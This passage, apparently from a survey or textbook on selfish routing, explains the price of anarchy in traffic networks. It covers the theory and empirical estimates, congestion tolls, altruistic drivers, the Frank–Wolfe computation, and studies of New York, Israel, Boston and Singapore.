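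A firm that splits its traffic among several routes accounts for the delay to its own vehicles. If it has f units on a road with load x, one more unit adds c(x) + f c'(x) to its total time. An extra unit from a second firm, with g units on the road, raises this marginal cost by c'(x) + f c''(x), while an extra unit from the first firm raises the second firm's marginal cost by c'(x) + g c''(x). As with interacting roads, a single function that all firms minimise exists only if these two effects are equal. They are equal for linear costs but generally not for curved ones.

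On Pigou's roads, N equal firms send N/(N + 1) of the traffic down the narrow road. A single firm controls all the traffic, so it reaches the optimum. With two firms the total cost is 1.04 times the optimum, with ten it is 1.22 times, and the ratio tends to 4/3 as the firms become small. The ratio can be higher on other networks, but Roughgarden and Schoppmann showed that it is at most 3/2 for such firms when costs are linear.

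### From finite to continuous traffic

When many travellers use each road, one more makes little difference. For linear costs a_e n + b_e, the discrete equilibrium inequality is

C(x) ≤ sum over all edges e of c_e(x_e) y_e + sum over all edges e of a_e y_e.

By the short proof of the 4/3 theorem, the first sum is at most C(y) + C(x)/4. If every road in use at the optimum carries at least k travellers, then a_e y_e is at most a_e y_e²/k, so the second sum is at most C(y)/k. Every equilibrium therefore costs at most

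(4/3)(1 + 1/k)

times the optimum. This is 1.47 for k = 10 and 1.35 for k = 100. For k = 1 it is 2.67, slightly above the exact value of 5/2.

Bad equilibria can disappear much sooner. Suppose we split each traveller in the six-road game into two travellers of half the size with the same routes. If all six take the detour, each needs time 5, but one who returned to the short route would need only 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, so the pattern is no longer an equilibrium.

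The same-power theorem also comes closer to holding as traffic grows. On the roads with costs (2 + ε)n and n, the ratio is 1.33 for two travellers, 1.06 for five and 1.0015 for 32. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) studies this growth in total demand, both for travellers who choose a fixed route and for those who choose at random.

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, distinguish two ways in which travellers can be small. If each traveller's size shrinks to zero as their number grows, the loads in every equilibrium converge to Wardrop equilibria, even if travellers choose routes at random. If travellers instead keep their size but each makes the trip only with a small probability, the loads stay random and approach Poisson distributions, the usual model for counts of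 rare independent events. The average loads then form a Wardrop equilibrium for adjusted costs, which account for the random number of others a traveller meets. For example, if a road's cost equals the number of travellers on it, its adjusted cost at average load x is 1 + x, the traveller plus an average of x others. The random loads in this second case link Wardrop equilibria to the day-to-day fluctuations of real traffic.

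### How fragile the worst equilibria are

In the equilibrium that attains 5/2, every traveller is indifferent between the detour and the short route. This is no accident. Let S be the total time that travellers would lose if each in turn returned to their optimal route while the others stayed put, divided by the social cost. The smoothness argument then bounds the ratio by λ/(1 − μ + S), which for linear costs is

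(5/3) / (2/3 + S).

The ratio can be 5/2 only if S is 0. Nobody gains by switching from an equilibrium, so S can be 0 only if nobody loses by switching either. If S is 1/6, the ratio is at most 2. Seaton and Brown published this bound in 2023, and in 2025 Singh and Brown found the same indifference to switching in games where players maximise payoffs. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, extend the result to other convex costs and to roads with tolls. They argue that games with worst-case equilibria need fine-tuning and are therefore unlikely to occur, and that travellers who randomise between equally good routes will easily leave such equilibria.

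The six-road game shows how this happens:

| Travellers on the detour | R | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first traveller to return to the short route has the same travel time as before, although the total time rises. Either of the other two can then save 2 by following, and the last one saves 4. The worst equilibrium is therefore a maximum of R.

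Piliouras and colleagues study what happens when travellers choose at random and gradually shift towards faster routes. If the other two take the detour with probabilities p and q, the short route saves a traveller 4 − 2(p + q) on average. This is positive unless both are certain to take it, so the traffic drifts away from the bad equilibrium. They also prove that in the other standard games that attain 5/2, travellers reach the bad equilibrium only from a negligible set of starting points. Adding a slight delay to the short routes would make the detour strictly better at the bad equilibrium and keep the ratio close to 5/2. Travellers who start there and switch one at a time would then stay, but Piliouras and colleagues argue that hardly any other starting point leads there.

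An equilibrium can be hard to leave even when travellers are nearly indifferent between routes. In the game with four private roads, each traveller loses only ε by taking the private route, so S is close to 0. But the equilibrium is unique, and travellers who stray from it return. A ratio of 1.5 can therefore persist under the same learning process that rules out 2.5.

Learning can also lead to a higher social cost than any equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues show that in the continuous model, travellers who react strongly to the delays they experience can keep overshooting the equilibrium. On two identical roads with cost x^d, for example, an even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, but all the traffic may end up switching back and forth together between the roads. The social cost is then 2^d times the optimum, or 16 times for d = 4.

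## Tolls and other changes to the costs travellers respond to

A road authority can bring selfish travellers to the social optimum by charging each traveller on edge e a toll of x c_e'(x), the delay they cause to others, as long as x c_e(x) is convex for every edge. Economists call this marginal-cost toll a Pigouvian toll, after Arthur Pigou, the economist who introduced the two-road example.

### Marginal-cost tolls

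On Pigou's roads, the toll is x on the narrow road and zero on the long one. These tolls split one unit of traffic evenly between the two roads. For the BPR cost a + b x⁴, the toll is 4b x⁴. It equals 60 per cent of the empty road's travel time at practical capacity and 9.6 times that travel time at twice that load.

To set these tolls, the authority needs to know only each road's load and cost curve, not where travellers are going. If roads interact, the toll on a road must also cover the delay that its users cause elsewhere, so a lorry driver would pay for holding up cars. The tolled cost of each road is then the rate at which the social cost grows with that road's load. Such costs always satisfy the symmetry condition, so a network with tolls has a Beckmann objective, the social cost, even if it has none without them.

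With finitely many travellers, the tolls can make the worst equilibrium worse. An example is the six-road game that attains the ratio 5/2, with the travel time on each h road changed from n to 2n. If all three travellers take the detour, each needs time 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. One who returned to the short route would need only 6 + 2 = 8, so the detours are not an equilibrium. Suppose each traveller now pays a toll equal to the delay they cause others, which is 2(n − 1) on an h road and n − 1 on a g road. Time and toll then add up to 13 on the detour, and to 10 + 3 = 13 for a traveller who returns to the short route, so the detours become an equilibrium. Their total travel time is 27, against 9 for the short routes, which are optimal and also an equilibrium under these tolls. The worst equilibrium therefore takes three times the optimal total time, which is more than the ratio of 5/2 that linear costs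 allow without tolls.

### Charging a fraction of the toll

Suppose the authority charges only a fraction t of the marginal-cost toll, with t between 0 and 1. Travellers then respond to

c_e(x) + t x c_e'(x) = (1 − t) c_e(x) + t m_e(x),

a mixture of travel time and marginal cost. The Beckmann objective for these costs is the same mixture of the two objectives,

(1 − t) Φ(x) + t C(x),

and the tolled equilibrium minimises it. As t grows from 0 to 1, the equilibrium moves from the minimum of Φ to the minimum of the social cost.

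The comparison argument for the averaged costs also works for the mixture. A term a x^j of an edge cost contributes (1 + tj)/(j + 1) times as much to the mixture as to the social cost. This factor falls as j rises, so for polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients the mixture is at least (1 + td)/(d + 1) times the social cost. It is never more than the social cost. The price of anarchy under the partial toll is therefore at most

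(d + 1) / (1 + td).

This gives d + 1 without a toll and 1 with the full one. As before, the comparison overstates the loss. The equilibrium inequality for the tolled costs gives the exact worst case, by the same method that sharpened the bounds for powers in a range. Add w times that inequality to the social cost. For linear costs, the constant terms then contribute at most w times their share of the optimal cost, and the terms ax at most u²/(4(u − 1)) times theirs, where u = w(1 + t). The two factors are equal at

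w = 4 / ((1 + t)(3 − t)),

which is therefore a bound for every network with linear costs. Two roads with costs x and 1 + t attain it. With one unit of traffic and the partial toll, everyone takes the first road at a social cost of 1, while the optimum costs (1 + t)(3 − t)/4.

| Fraction t of the toll | Linear, comparison bound | Linear, exact | Degree 4, comparison bound | Degree 4, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
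| 0 | 2 | 1.333 | 5 | 2.151 |
| 1/4 | 1.600 | 1.164 | 2.500 | 1.374 |
| 1/2 | 1.333 | 1.067 | 1.667 | 1.126 |
| 3/4 | 1.143 | 1.016 | 1.250 | 1.027 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first part of the toll brings most of the benefit, because the social cost is nearly flat around its minimum. For 4 units of traffic on two roads with costs x² and 2 + x, half of the marginal-cost toll lowers the social cost from 16 to 14.73. The full toll lowers it to 14.62, so half the toll achieves 92 per cent of the saving.

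Tolls that are too high can also raise the social cost. For linear costs and a toll t > 1 times the right size, the same method with w = 1 gives a worst case of (1 + t)²/(4t). Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between a road with cost x and a road that always takes 9/4. The optimum sends everyone down the first road. A toll of twice the right size moves a quarter of the traffic to the second, and the social cost rises from 1 to 1.125. The worst case reaches 4/3, the same as with no toll, only when the toll is three times the right size.

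### Altruistic travellers

Even without a toll, travellers might give some weight to the delay they cause others. In *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008), Chen and Kempe assume that the cost each traveller perceives combines their own travel time with this delay. If everyone gives the delay the weight β, the perceived cost is c_e(x) + β x c_e'(x). This equals the cost under a fraction β of the marginal-cost toll, so the formulas above apply with β in place of t.

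Chen and Kempe prove that if every traveller's weight is at least β and x c_e(x) is convex, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network, however steep the costs. When all travellers share the same β, this follows from the mixed objective, which is at least β times the social cost because it contains β C(x) and Φ is never negative. For polynomials, (d + 1)/(1 + βd) is below 1/β and approaches it as d grows. If travellers care a tenth as much about others' time as about their own, the price of anarchy is at most ten, whereas for purely selfish travellers it can be arbitrarily large if the costs are steep enough.

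The guarantee fails if some travellers are purely selfish, because their β is 0. This case matters to designers of autonomous vehicles, who could program a fleet to respond to marginal costs while human drivers keep choosing the fastest route. On parallel roads, a larger share of altruists always improves the worst equilibrium, but on other networks it can make it worse. One example is Braess's network with the free link, a demand of 2, and an added direct road from s to t that always takes 2.9. If everyone is selfish, the traffic divides between the two old routes, each trip takes 2, and the total is 4. The optimum is 3.995, only slightly less.

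Now suppose half of the travellers are fully altruistic. They all take the direct road, which costs 2.9, because an old route has a marginal cost of 3 and they want to spare the others some delay. The remaining unit of selfish traffic is just enough to fill the free link, which nobody used before. All of it crosses the link, and each of those trips still takes 2. The altruists' longer trips therefore save nobody any time, and the total rises to 4.9.

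*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) shows that, with linear costs, a mix of selfish and altruistic travellers can take up to 1.5 times as long as an all-selfish population. This exceeds the worst loss from selfishness alone, and the harm is greatest when the population is evenly split. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) shows that a mix does no harm in networks made only of parts joined in series or in parallel. Braess's network does not have this structure because of its added link.

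### Payments as a cost

So far the social cost has included only travel time, but drivers may also count the tolls they pay. On Pigou's roads with a demand of r ≤ 1/2, the marginal-cost toll changes nobody's route, since everyone takes the narrow road with or without it, but it raises the drivers' total cost, including tolls, from r² to 2r².

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, asked whether tolls still help if the payments count as a loss. For linear costs, marginal-cost tolls never do. By the scaling rule from the proof of the 4/3 theorem, the marginal cost of an edge is its travel time at twice the load. Time plus toll therefore equals the travel time in the same network with twice the traffic and no tolls. With one origin and one destination, the equilibrium travel time never falls as demand grows, so the tolls never make travellers better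 off. With several origin-destination pairs, the tolls never reduce the sum of time and tolls over all travellers.

The scaling rule extends this to BPR costs that share the fourth power. For these costs, travel time plus toll equals the untolled travel time at 1.495 times the traffic. Leaving aside any benefit from spending the revenue, drivers in a fully tolled city therefore face the same costs as drivers in an untolled city with about 50% more cars.

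Other tolls can help even when toll payments count as a cost to travellers. In Braess's simplified network with one unit of traffic, a toll of 1/2 on the free link makes the new route cost at least as much as the old ones. Nobody uses the link or pays the toll, and each trip takes 3/2 instead of 2. Closing the link would have the same effect. Cole and colleagues showed that for linear costs no toll can do better than closing roads, so the largest possible gain is a factor of 4/3. With general costs, tolls can do better than closures, and marginal-cost tolls can also help. Course slides by Papalexidis give the largest possible gain with general costs as a factor of n/2 for a network with n nodes.

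The usual reply to this objection is that a toll transfers money and does not destroy it. Suppose 4 units of traffic choose between roads with costs x² and 2 + x. The marginal-cost tolls at the optimum are 4.64 and 2.48, which raise 13.20 and save 1.38 of travel time. Only the difference between the tolls affects route choice, so the authority can achieve the same saving by charging 2.16 on the first road and nothing on the second, which raises 3.29. Each traveller's cost, including any toll, is then 4.48, compared with 4 before. Refunding the revenue equally gives each traveller 0.82 and lowers the net cost to 3.66. Every traveller gains, so the objection is decisive only if the authority wastes the money.

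### Travellers who value time differently

Travellers differ in how much they would pay to save an hour, but a marginal-cost toll in dollars assumes a single exchange rate between time and money. If half of the travellers in the example with the direct road hardly care about money, the tolls change the routes of only the other half, who take the direct road as the altruists did. The total travel time again rises from 4 to about 4.9.

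Fixed tolls avoid this problem if the authority knows the demand and how much each group values its time. In *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden proved that when all travellers share one origin and one destination, some set of fixed tolls makes the social optimum an equilibrium. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, and Yang and Huang extended the result to many origins and destinations.

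Linear programming can be used to prove that such tolls exist. The proof fixes each edge's travel time at its value in the optimum y, then assigns travellers to routes so that the total money value of their time is as low as possible, with each edge e carrying at most y_e. Each limit has a shadow price, the amount by which the total would fall if the edge had room for one more unit of traffic, and this price is the toll. By linear-programming duality, every traveller is then on a route that minimises the tolls plus the money value they place on their travel time. If all travel times are positive, the loads also equal y exactly, because a pattern with a lower load on some edge and a higher load on none would have a lower total travel time than the optimum.

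In the example with the direct road, the optimum puts 0.95 units on each old route and 0.1 on the direct road. Suppose the richer half of the travellers value their time a hundred times as highly as the poorer half, and let one unit of money be worth one unit of time to the poorer half. Tolls of 0.95 on each congestible edge and 5 on the link then make the optimum an equilibrium. Poorer travellers are indifferent between an old route and the direct road. For richer travellers, the link would save time worth 5 but add 5.95 in tolls.

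An authority rarely has all the information it needs to set ideal tolls. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019), in *Utilizing Information Optimally to Influence Distributed Network Routing*, calculated how much each piece of information helps on two parallel roads with linear costs. In their main example, the most price-sensitive travellers react to a toll ten times as strongly as the least sensitive. An authority that knows only this range does best to charge about 0.23 of the toll that would suit the least sensitive group. That group then responds as if to a toll of t = 0.23, and the most sensitive as if to t = 2.26. The worst-case price of anarchy is 1.176 at both extremes.

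| What the authority knows besides the range | Worst-case price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| No toll at all | 1.333 |
| Nothing more | 1.176 |
| The average sensitivity | 1.139 |
| The two roads' cost functions | 1.09 |
| Both | 1.049 |

In the worst case, then, knowing the roads helps more than knowing the drivers. The opposite is true if the average sensitivity is close to either end of the range, because nearly all travellers must then have similar sensitivities. These figures do not apply to networks with a Braess link, where a toll can make traffic worse than no toll if travellers differ in sensitivity.

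### Tolls set for the wrong demand

Unlike a fixed toll, a toll that varies with the load adjusts when demand changes, but most road operators cannot change their prices by the minute. Suppose the authority fixes the tolls at 4.64 and 2.48, the values for a demand of 4 on roads with costs x² and 2 + x, and demand then changes.

| Demand | Social optimum | No toll | Tolls fixed for a demand of 4 |
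|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 14.62 | 16 | 14.62 |
| 8 | 55.86 | 58.39 | 56.18 |

If demand doubles, the old tolls still achieve 87 per cent of the possible saving. If demand falls to 1, they push traffic off a road that is no longer congested, and total travel time is 28 per cent higher than without tolls. This is one reason for lower tolls at night.

*Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) studies increases in demand. It adds a second fixed charge to the tolls for the expected demand, aimed at links that would become bottlenecks. It identifies these links from the map alone, using a measure called Forman–Ricci curvature. A link scores badly if many other roads meet at its two ends and few short detours run around it. The extra charge is the square of that score times the steepness of the link's travel time, scaled by a common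 factor λ. Since the charge does not depend on the load, it adds only a linear term to the Beckmann objective, and ordinary traffic software can compute the new equilibrium.

They tested the scheme on eight networks with 76 to 2,950 links and compared it with tolls recomputed for each new demand. On four networks, the extra charge brought the loads on the bottleneck links 13 to 20 per cent closer to their optimal values when demand grew on selected trips, and 22 to 29 per cent closer when demand grew everywhere. The charge made little difference for Barcelona and Winnipeg. For Sioux Falls and Chicago, the best value of λ was zero, so the scheme brought no improvement.

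The extra charge shifts traffic away from fragile links but hardly saves any time. The worst ratio to the optimal cost changed by only −0.12 to +0.22 per cent. Paul and colleagues also prove that, under one condition, the extra charge gives a better guarantee than the old tolls alone. An authority cannot check this condition in advance because it depends on the ideal tolls for the new demand.

### Raising costs without collecting money

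Under the strictest accounting, every increase in cost is a pure loss, like time spent waiting at a barrier. On parallel roads, a continuous increase then never helps. If it moves traffic, some road carries more than before and takes at least as long as it used to. All used roads take equally long at equilibrium, so no driver is better off.

This argument does not apply to sudden increases in cost, because the load on a road can stop at the point where its cost jumps while a road that looks slower stays in use. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, by Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, proposes such jumps for linear costs. The jumps are fixed before the demand is known, so they must work for every demand, and each road's cost may depend only on its own load.

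Their simple scheme closes a road to further traffic once it reaches a threshold. To see how it works, scale the two roads so that their costs are x and 1 + x/R. A planner starts using the second road at a demand of 1/2, but selfish travellers wait until the demand is 1. The price of anarchy is highest at that moment, where it equals

(4 + 4R) / (4 + 3R).

This is close to 4/3 if the second road is very wide (R is large). In that case the scheme caps the load on the first road at 1/2, which is the load at which a planner would start using the second road. If s more units arrive, the social cost under the cap is 1/4 + s + s²/R. The optimum is 1/4 + s + s²/(R + 1), because a planner would split the extra traffic between the two roads. The ratio of the capped cost to the optimum stays below 1 + 1/R.

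A cap therefore helps when R is large and hurts when R is small, and both limits equal 5/4 at R = 4. If the authority caps the first road only when R exceeds 4, the ratio for two roads is never above 5/4.

A better scheme reopens the first road when traffic is heavy. Once the load on that road passes a lower threshold, its cost jumps to the value it would have at a higher threshold. The cost stays there until the load reaches the higher threshold, after which the original cost applies again. With the best choice of thresholds, the worst ratio for two roads is between 1.191 and 1.192, and no scheme with nondecreasing costs can do better.

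Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that a speed limit could produce the jump and that access control, which admits a limited number of cars per minute, could approximate the cap. Their proofs cover only parallel roads, and it was an open problem when they wrote whether similar schemes help on general networks.

### New York's cordon charge

Cities that charge for congestion use much cruder tolls than any of these. New York's programme, the first in the United States, began in January 2025. Passenger cars pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends, and 75 per cent less at other times. Lorries pay more. Taxi and ride-hailing passengers instead pay an extra $0.75 or $1.50 per trip. The motorways along the two rivers are exempt.

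This is not a marginal-cost toll, because a driver pays the same for one block as for a day of circling, and the same on a quiet street as on a jammed one. Most of the region's roads are free. The charge could push traffic onto those roads and slow them down, or it could persuade people not to drive, which would speed up the free roads too. The basic routing model allows only the first effect because its demand is fixed, but the 1956 version allows both because demand falls as trips become more costly. In a survey before the launch, 90 per cent of economists expected much less congestion inside the zone, but most were unsure about the roads just outside.

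*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, August 2026) measured both effects with anonymised Google Maps trips, comparing New York's speeds with those of a weighted mixture of other large US cities. Average speeds inside the zone rose by 11 per cent. The gain was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, which would fit drivers returning once they learned that the roads were faster. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine-particle pollution, spending in shops and restaurants, or the number of pedestrians.

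Roads outside the zone also became faster. For each stretch of road, Cook and colleagues calculated the share of drivers before the charge whose trip also crossed the zone. Speeds rose by 6.4 per cent on average where that share was above 80 per cent, as in the tunnels into Manhattan, and by 1 to 1.5 per cent on motorways and main roads where it was below 20 per cent. Trips into the zone became 3.7 per cent faster, trips out of it 6.2 per cent, and trips that never touched it between 0.4 and 1.9 per cent. Little traffic seems to have shifted in a way that slowed other roads.

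Cook and colleagues attribute the size of the gains to steep congestion curves, on which a small drop in traffic saves a lot of time. Under the BPR formula, for example, 4 per cent fewer cars on a road at twice its practical capacity would raise the speed by about 12 per cent. Untolled trips vastly outnumber tolled ones, so their small gains make up most of the total benefit to drivers. A marginal-cost toll would have charged for many of those trips too. New York's charge shows that a crude toll can speed up a network, but the study does not measure how close the result is to the optimum.

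### An Israeli experiment with charges per kilometre

A charge that depends on when and where each kilometre is driven comes closer to the theory. *Road Pricing under Heterogeneity* (Ater, Ross and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studies such a charge in an experiment with nearly 10,000 Israeli volunteers. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Travel choices and toll revenue shape the gains from congestion pricing*, the experiment ran from November 2019 to November 2021. The researchers first recorded each participant's driving for six months without charging. After that, every kilometre driven at a congested time and place reduced a virtual budget, and participants received whatever was left in cash. Because drivers joined at different times, the researchers could compare those who already faced charges with those who did not yet face them.

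In the talk *Can Usage-Based Pricing Reduce Traffic Congestion?*, Vasserman (2024) reported that the experiment reduced congested driving by about 10 per cent. Drivers made fewer trips and moved others to a different time or route. The people who responded most had contributed more to congestion, had more flexible schedules and lived closer to good public transport. They were not noticeably richer or poorer than the rest. Vasserman estimated from sensor data on Israel's largest motorway that such a change in behaviour would raise speeds by up to 30 per cent at the most congested times.

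Ater and colleagues then modelled the same charges for all drivers in the Central District around Tel Aviv, including how easing one bottleneck shifts traffic to the next. They estimate that if drivers get all the revenue back, they gain about as much as they would from an extra lane on every motorway in the area, before construction costs. The revenue would also be enough to compensate everyone the charges leave worse off. These estimates, which come from real drivers instead of the two-road example, answer the objection about payments, but only if the government returns the money.

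The participants were volunteers, and most of the experiment took place during the pandemic, so drivers elsewhere may respond differently. The model also leaves out most long-run changes, such as people moving house or changing jobs because of the charges.

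## The inefficiency of real road networks

No city assigns every driver a route, so nobody can observe the socially optimal traffic pattern. To estimate the price of anarchy on real roads, researchers have to compute that pattern from a model or bound its cost. Most also compute the equilibrium.

### Computing both patterns

The Frank–Wolfe method finds an equilibrium by minimising the Beckmann objective Φ. It starts from any pattern that meets the demand and repeats four steps:

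1. Work out the travel time of every edge at its present load.
2. Find the fastest route for each origin-destination pair at these times, and send all the pair's traffic along it. The loads that result are the target.
3. Move every load the same fraction s of the way to its target, with the s that makes Φ lowest.
4. Stop if switching everyone to the fastest routes would save almost no time at the present travel times. Otherwise start again.

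Φ falls faster towards this target than towards any other pattern. A small move from loads x towards a pattern y changes Φ at a rate equal to the sum of c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e), which is lowest when y puts everybody on a fastest route at current travel times. The method also needs no list of routes, because one search finds the fastest routes from an origin to all its destinations. Each round therefore takes only one search per origin, even in a network with a billion routes.

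Take the roads with costs x² and 2 + x, and let the 4 units of traffic start with 1 on the first road and 3 on the second. The travel times are 1 and 5, so the target has all 4 units on the first road. After a move of size s, the loads are 1 + 3s and 3 − 3s, and Φ is lowest where the two times are equal:

(1 + 3s)² = 5 − 3s.

The solution is s = 1/3, which gives the equilibrium, 2 units on each road.

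The same program computes the optimum if the marginal costs 3x² and 2 + 2x replace the travel times. These costs are 3 and 8 at the start, so the target is the same, but the best move now satisfies 3(1 + 3s)² = 8 − 6s. This gives s ≈ 0.174 and the optimal loads of 1.52 and 2.48. For roads that follow the BPR formula, only the coefficient changes, from 0.15 to 0.75. Boyles and colleagues therefore call the two problems mathematically equivalent. The price of anarchy is then the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the total at the optimum, both computed with the original costs.

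With only two roads, one step is enough, because traffic can move in only one direction. Suppose a third road opens that always takes time 3. The table shows the method's steps, starting from the old equilibrium. The last column, which the stopping test uses, is the total time drivers would save if they all took the fastest road and travel times stayed the same.

| | Loads | Travel times | Target | Possible saving |
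|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 3 | third road | 4.00 |
| After one step | 1.56, 1.56, 0.88 | 2.44, 3.56, 3 | first road | 2.25 |
| After two steps | 1.81, 1.41, 0.79 | 3.26, 3.41, 3 | third road | 1.04 |
| Equilibrium | 1.73, 1, 1.27 | 3, 3, 3 | none | 0 |

The first step takes too much traffic off the first road, because it shrinks both old loads by the same fraction. The second step puts some back, but takes part of it from the third road, which already had too little traffic. This zigzagging slows the method down near the minimum.

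### Boston, London and New York

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, computed both patterns for the main roads of three cities. For Boston they took road lengths and lane counts from Google Maps, assumed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour everywhere, and set capacity at about 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane. They used the BPR formula with a coefficient of 0.2 and a power of 10, values that an earlier researcher had fitted to traffic data. With these values, a road at 80 per cent of capacity takes only 2 per cent longer to travel than an empty one, but a road at 150 per cent of capacity takes more than twelve times as long.

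In each city they sent traffic between a single origin and a single destination and varied the amount.

| | Boston | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 88 | 82 | 125 |
| Road links | 246 | 217 | 319 |
| Trip | Harvard Square to Boston Common | Borough to Farringdon | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel |
| Highest price of anarchy | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Links whose closure would shorten trips | 6 | 7 | 12 |

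Boston's ratio reaches its peak of 1.30 at 10,000 vehicles an hour. Drivers there then spend 30 per cent more time travelling than they would at the optimum. The excess is 23 per cent of their actual travel time, not 30 per cent as Youn and colleagues conclude. Even the peak ratio is far below 3.51, the worst case for cost functions of degree 10.

The last row of the table gives the number of roads that behave like the free link in Braess's network. Youn and colleagues closed one link at a time in heavy traffic (10,000 vehicles an hour in Boston and London, 18,000 in New York) and recomputed the equilibrium. Most closures made trips longer. The researchers warn that other origins and destinations would give a different list of Braess-like roads, so a city could not use theirs to decide which streets to close.

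They also use random networks of 100 nodes with linear costs ax + b to explain where the peak lies. The loss is greatest between light and heavy traffic, roughly where congestion makes a trip take twice as long as it would on empty roads.

### What such calculations assume

The peaks in these three cities are far above the 1.005 that Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found for Sioux Falls at its median load. The two calculations differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. The Sioux Falls costs mostly have a power of 4, not 10. The Sioux Falls figure is also for one typical level of traffic, while the city figures are the highest at any level.

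The inefficiency also depends on demand. In the city calculations, drivers from Harvard Square to Boston Common have the whole network to themselves. A planner can save time by sending some of them down empty side streets, but in a real rush hour those streets carry other people's trips. The Sioux Falls calculation includes the whole city's trips at once. Youn and colleagues tried several origins and destinations together only on artificial networks, and they say that case needs more work.

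Both calculations also assume that drivers are at equilibrium. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, criticize an earlier study by Buriol and colleagues for the same assumption. That study ran the Frank–Wolfe algorithm on benchmark road networks. This method shows how large the ratio is if the model is right, but it cannot test the model.

Observed traffic can replace some of the assumptions. Another paper called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, by Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), estimated demand and drivers' preferences from traffic data for Eastern Massachusetts. Beckmann's theorem gives the equilibrium loads for known costs as those that minimise Φ. The paper used inverse optimisation, which looks for the costs under which the observed loads come closest to minimising Φ. According to Monnot and colleagues, the average estimate of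 the price of anarchy was about 1.5. Linear costs cannot produce a ratio above 4/3, so this result depends on how steep the inferred cost curves are. The estimate reflects drivers' actual routes, but the method still assumes that those routes are close to an equilibrium.

Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, used billions of mobile phone records to estimate morning peak travel demand in five cities. They simulated a central routing service that gives varying weight to the social good. Moderate weights were enough to reduce total travel time significantly, just as a partial toll brings most of the benefit of a full one.

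Even with perfect data, the price of anarchy depends on how one defines social cost. The usual definition counts an hour of anyone's time equally. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) drops this assumption in a model of Zurich with 188 nodes, 525 edges and 14,178 trips from a simulated day. It computes the ratio for a range of tolls per kilometre under several assumptions about how far one can compare the preferences of different groups. The toll at which inefficiency is highest depends on the assumption, so two planners with the same data could disagree about which toll to avoid.

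### Commuters in Singapore

Monnot and colleagues tried to measure the loss without cost functions or a table of demands. They used data from Singapore's National Science Experiment, in which students carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. The cleaned data covered the morning trips of 15,875 students to 89 schools, and 57 per cent of the students used public transport.

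In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, a first version from March 2017, Monnot and colleagues divided the total recorded travel time by the time that Google Directions gave for the same trips. The ratio was 1.11 with Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.22 with its times for light traffic, which they presented as lower and upper bounds on the price of anarchy. For cars alone, the ratios were 1.40 and 1.94.

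The lower bound is doubtful. At a Wardrop equilibrium every driver takes a fastest route, so a recorded trip should take as long as Google's best route in the same traffic, and the ratio should be about 1. A ratio of 1.40 is more likely to come from detours, stops along the way or errors in the predicted times than from selfish routing.

The August 2017 version gives only an upper bound on the price of anarchy. No planner can make a trip faster than it would be on an empty road, so the total time on empty roads is at most the total time at the optimum. The recorded time divided by the empty-road time is therefore at least the price of anarchy. The journal version (2022) calls this a bound "via Long Division". The bound was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.23 to 1.37 on individual days.

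Public transport accounts for about three quarters of the empty-road time in this calculation, so the ratio of 1.34 mostly describes buses and trains, for which the ratio was 1.18. For cars it was 1.86. The car ratio is a weak limit on the inefficiency, but combining it with the worst-case theory gives a tighter one. If car trips take 1.86 times as long as on empty roads, the empty travel time makes up at least 54 per cent of the total. With costs of degree 4, the bound for roads that take time when empty is then about 1.33. This assumes that the traffic is at equilibrium and that the students' trips are typical of all car trips. The second assumption is uncertain because few of the schools are in the city centre, where many adults work.

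The same data show how close the students were to an equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues grouped students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes, went to the same school and used the same kind of transport. Those who were not the fastest in their group took on average about 6 minutes longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged 29 minutes. The median gap was 4 minutes 40 seconds, and for one in twenty it was more than 22 minutes. Some of this gap is noise, because students in the same group could live several minutes' walk apart.

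Among students who kept to one means of transport, 94 per cent took the same route every day. Monnot and colleagues also found that the same student was always the fastest in about half of the groups they could compare over several days. This is weak evidence of stable habits, because it would happen by chance half the time in a group of two observed on two days. The students seem to have had settled habits that were not always the quickest choices.

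### When drivers accept slightly slower routes

Habits of this kind matter because a small tolerance for slower routes can change total travel time a great deal. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study traffic in which every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one. They call such a pattern an ε-approximate equilibrium. The smoothness argument already limits its cost relative to the optimum, but for linear costs that limit is never below 4/3, however small ε is. Cheng and Jiang compare the pattern with the exact equilibrium instead. For costs of degree d and small ε, the social cost can be higher or lower than at equilibrium by a fraction of about

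√(dε).

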